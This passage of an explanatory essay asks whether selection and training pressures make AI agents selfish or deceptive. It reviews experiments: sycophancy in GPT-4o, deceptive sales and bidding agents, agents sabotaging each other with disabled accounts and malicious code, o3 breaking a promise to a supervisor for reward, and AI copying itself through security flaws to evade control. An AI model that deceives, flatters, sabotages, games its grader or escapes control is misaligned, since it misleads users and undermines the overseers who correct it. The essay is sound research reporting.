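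No system in this example needs a selfish goal or a plan to survive, so Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity does not apply. The result does depend on deception raising the score. Selection would work against deception if evaluators caught and penalised it often enough. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would help against deception of evaluators, but not necessarily against deception of other agents, which is Hammond and colleagues' main concern. For example, a negotiating agent's profits are an objective measure, but lying to the other side may increase them.

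Boudry also disputes that today's language models deceive in the relevant sense. In biology, he argues, a deceiver's genes spread because the deception works, whereas a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks the models appear to deceive because they imitate human text. But developers use people's reactions to deployed models to train later versions, so a model's behaviour can affect its successors.

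### Do selectors want what is good for everyone?

Developers may also encourage a bad trait by selecting for something that people like. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that training models on human approval could make them sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

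OpenAI controlled every step, from the choice of training signal to the release, so this was domestication by Boudry and Friederich's definition. It still favoured a bad trait, because users approved in the moment of responses that did not serve them well. The withdrawal also supports the other side. Two months earlier, Boudry (2025) had predicted in a popular essay, *The Selfish Machine*, that companies would rush to correct chatbots that behaved dangerously, and OpenAI did act quickly once the problem was public. However, the case involved adjustments to a single model, so it provides little evidence about competition among many.

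Sycophancy is also comparatively easy to correct, because it harms the developer's own customers, but deceptiveness or aggression towards other agents can benefit the customer. Suppose ten firms understand their agents perfectly and can each freely choose to switch to a more ruthless negotiating agent. Switching earns a firm 2 extra points, whatever the others do, and takes half a point from each of the other nine. If all ten switch, each gains 2 points and loses 4.5, leaving it 2.5 points worse off.

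Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, make a similar point about AI models that anyone can download and modify. Even if the original developer selects for docility, they argue, platforms may later select for engagement or for getting past filters, and attackers may select for offensive ability. Boudry replies that people who select for different traits are still breeders. Thousands of people bred dogs without central direction, and their varied preferences produced very different dogs. He argues that such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish. He accepts that some selectors will cause harm, and compares them to tobacco companies that designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes this harm to human intentions, so he thinks calling the product selfish explains nothing.

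Boudry and Friederich's criticism has some force against Hendrycks, who predicts that selfishness will come to dominate across the whole population of AI systems. It is much weaker against the claim that Hammond and colleagues make about selection pressures in multi-agent systems. They cite Hendrycks as one of their sources, but they count developers' and consumers' choices as selection pressures from the start. If customers reward agents that bluff, bluffing can spread, whether the process is more like product design or natural selection.

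### How close AI is to going feral

The remaining disagreement is about whether people will keep control of AI systems' reproduction. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry and Friederich similarly distinguish domesticated from feral AI. Unlike Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues do not say that market competition already amounts to blind selection, but they think some current methods are moving towards blind selection.

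One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving programming problems, and that an agent's test results largely determine whether it has successors. He contrasts the system with Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without a goal set by anyone. Parasites and arms races evolved in Tierra, but only inside a closed simulation.

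In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite more recent evidence that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. Müller and colleagues say that these abilities did not result from evolution, but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also warn that imperfect attempts to eliminate such systems would favour those best at evading control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

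Boudry agrees with the warning about resistance and finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and well-behaved AI systems help hunt down the feral ones. Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is too great to rely on such expectations, and want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Boudry rejects their general appeal to precaution, because delaying a useful technology also has downsides, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

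## What experiments have found

To test Hammond and colleagues' claim directly, researchers would run competitions between AI agents, copy the most successful agents and check whether aggression, spite or deceptiveness spread. They would also run a comparison group in which agents were copied at random, because traits can change over generations for reasons unrelated to success. Experiments on language models have so far done parts of this, with mixed results.

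### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of a language model play the Donor Game. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair can give the other any share of its units. The recipient gets twice the amount given. The same two agents never meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor directly. But the donor sees what share the recipient gave its partner in the previous round, and what share that partner had given in the round before, up to three rounds back. At the end the six richest agents survive, and six new ones write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The game then starts again, for ten generations in all.

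Selection removes half the agents however rich the group becomes, so an agent's survival depends on how much it has relative to the others. A gift by itself therefore hurts the giver's chances. If an agent gives away 10 units, one of its eleven rivals receives 20, so the agent's lead over their average falls by 10 + 20/11, or about 11.8. A good reputation can make up for that loss. If the gift leads a later partner to give 6 units more than it otherwise would, the agent gains 12 and the partner loses 6, which raises the agent's lead by 12 + 6/11, or about 12.5.

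Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average and ended far richer than the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash came second, with little lasting improvement. GPT-4o came last, and its agents' resources fell slightly in all five runs. In the best run of each model, the average share that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent began by giving away 62% of its resources and gave less to recipients who had given under 24%.

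Relative selection therefore does not have to produce selfishness, but it is less clear that selection produced the cooperation. The two Claude runs out of five that failed to build any cooperation were the least generous at the start, with average first-generation gifts of 44% and 47%, against 50% to 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If newcomers tend to be more generous regardless of who survives, cooperation would grow even if the survivors were chosen at random. In the Price equation, that growth would count as a difference between offspring and parents, not as selection. There was also some sign of selection, since more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run and in only two of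 the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak.

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. With twelve players, spending 1 unit this way reduces an agent's lead over the average of the others by about 0.8 (1 − 2/11), so spite brings no immediate gain. Gemini agents still punished in 14% of encounters, and their societies ended much poorer than without the option. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, and their societies ended somewhat richer than without it. The two populations were under the same selection rule but behaved very differently because they started from different models.

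All three models date from 2024, and each society used only one of them. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a later simulation with a different design, likewise found that selfish agents fared badly in every setting and that the most cooperative types had the most stable survival rates.

### Selection with a control group

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the comparison that Vallinder and Hughes lacked. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same multiplication problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. When an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote a variation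 on the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent with that prompt replaced the bankrupt one.

One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) an agent produced. At the start, a typical agent used 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In the control group, agents disappeared at random, and the model copied prompts chosen at random.

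| Population | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charges per token | 37% | 10% | 309 and 160 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 310 and 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although the market did not reward mistakes. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but used more tokens, so selection for brevity removed the working and lowered accuracy. Late prompts in this market included the instruction "Do not write a single word". The agents could not have planned this, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them about prices or bankruptcy and gave them no feedback.

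In the first market, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with selection and by 29 points in the control group, which had no selection. The control group's rise apparently happened because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, though with ten runs per group it could be chance. Without a control group, all 57 points would have seemed to come from selection.

This experiment is the clearest evidence so far that selection among AI agents can spread a bad trait that nobody chose and no agent pursued. The underlying model never changed, so the agents could still do the sums but no longer tended to work through them. The market paid for any answer, as a customer who cannot check the arithmetic might. But the agents never interacted, so they had no chance to attack, cheat or spite a rival, and the experiment does not show whether selection would have favoured doing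 so.

### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied deception directly. They had two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages on new topics for harmful content.

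The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
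| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou found that harmful behaviour rose in nine of the ten model-behaviour pairings, whichever training method they used. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by up to 29% even as its posts became more popular. The increases look larger in relative than in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales, for example, rose by 57%, or about five more misleading pitches per thousand. Some of the flagged errors were also small. One post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the source article said at least 78.

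The abstract pairs gains in popularity with rises in harm, but two of its three pairs mix results from different models or training methods. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods, and the one that produced the 6.3% increase raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. For elections, the gain in vote share comes from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all describe one model and one method. The abstract of the version that El and Zou presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeats the same pairs. The "increase in sales" also comes from comparing the trained model with its untrained version, with simulated customers preferring the trained model's pitch about 56% of the time.

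Deception did not always help, either. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading under the first method, but customers preferred them to the old ones only 50.08% of the time. This weakens the case that the model learned to lie because lying increased sales. It might instead have picked up a more boastful style that happened to include more false claims.

A larger problem is that the design hardly involves competition between agents. The two messages came from the same model, and neither was a reply to the other. A company with no competitors could use the same procedure to choose between two drafts of an advertisement. El and Zou tested training on an audience's approval, which is a selection pressure in Hammond and colleagues' sense but does not need a rival. To find out what competition adds, they could train another copy of each model on the audience's ratings of one message at a time.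 If that copy misled people just as often, competition would not be the cause.

The audience could not look anything up, so a false claim carried no penalty if it sounded plausible. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the effect.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid against each other for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each had a private profile that listed its true abilities and costs. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise what the client wants. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which compared each statement with the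 bidder's private profile.

Ying and colleagues tested six models as bidders that, after a session, learned whether they had won, reflected on why and rewrote their own instructions. When the instructions neither permitted nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 0.06 to 0.48, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The other five models also won more often and deceived in more of their turns. The models' notes suggest that much of the deception was deliberate. In a smaller test whose instructions permitted deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of turns.

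Deception was already common before the single revision, with at least one false statement in between 84% and 94% of sessions across the six models. The revision therefore made dishonest agents somewhat more dishonest, so the experiment offers little evidence about how honest agents might become deceptive.

The jump in win rates is also hard to interpret. The "before" figures match those from a separate test in which each bidder sent a single proposal and the client rarely chose either bidder. When bidders debated over several turns, one of them always won. If the later figures come from debates, the change of format may explain part of the rise. The deception figures are also odd, because with one message per session, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of deceptive sessions, but for GPT-5 the two are 0.64 and 0.94.

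Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. To show this, they would need to find that a rare honest bidder does worse in a population of deceivers than the deceivers do. Two deceivers competing for one contract each win half the time on average, so an honest newcomer would have to win less than half of its contests against them. Ying and colleagues did not test this. They had one bidder revise its strategy once, with no population, no copying of winners and no later generations. As Pilgrim and colleagues also observe, this is learning by an individual agent. The revision could be the first step towards a stable strategy or towards one that the bidder abandons at its next revision.

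Some of the results count against stability. In the smaller test, with 10 scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues told some bidders to win by being the best option and not to lie. Gemini won every contract under this guidance. In nine scenarios that the bidders had not seen, Qwen won 67% of the time with the same guidance, compared with 100% when encouraged to deceive and 11% to 22% for bidders that had not revised their strategies. However, the bidders told not to lie still made false statements in about 40% of their turns, and the experiment did not include a bidder that was simply honest.

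The setting also favoured liars. The honesty guidance warned that being caught would ruin a bidder's reputation, but the client could not verify any claim and had no record of earlier contracts. In the Donor Game, such a record could make generosity advantageous. If the client had learned after 14 days that the shop had not been delivered, the same bidders might have learned something different from winning.

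### Conflict without selection, selection without rivals

Agents can also sabotage one another without selection pressure. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers assigned three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

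The agents competed because their orders were incompatible, and no agent was copied more for winning. The outcome depended on the model. Of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. There would be selection if a developer kept whichever agent got its own language installed, and this could favor locking out the others, since that is one way to get a language installed. Even then, selection might have little effect at first, because it needs variation and Anthropic found that copies of one model tend to act alike. In another test, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Pilgrim and colleagues had to create variation by rewriting prompts.

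Training can favour dishonesty even when a model has no rivals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained each version further on invented documents about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Then they gave it a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Over the original training run, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed would score well.

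To show that rivalry makes agents dishonest, a study therefore needs to compare competing agents with agents trained alone. The effect may not be general, though. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Researchers have begun to work out when training should favour such a trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when training should favour reasoning about reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, with enough variety, reward-seeking prevails even if it starts out very rare.
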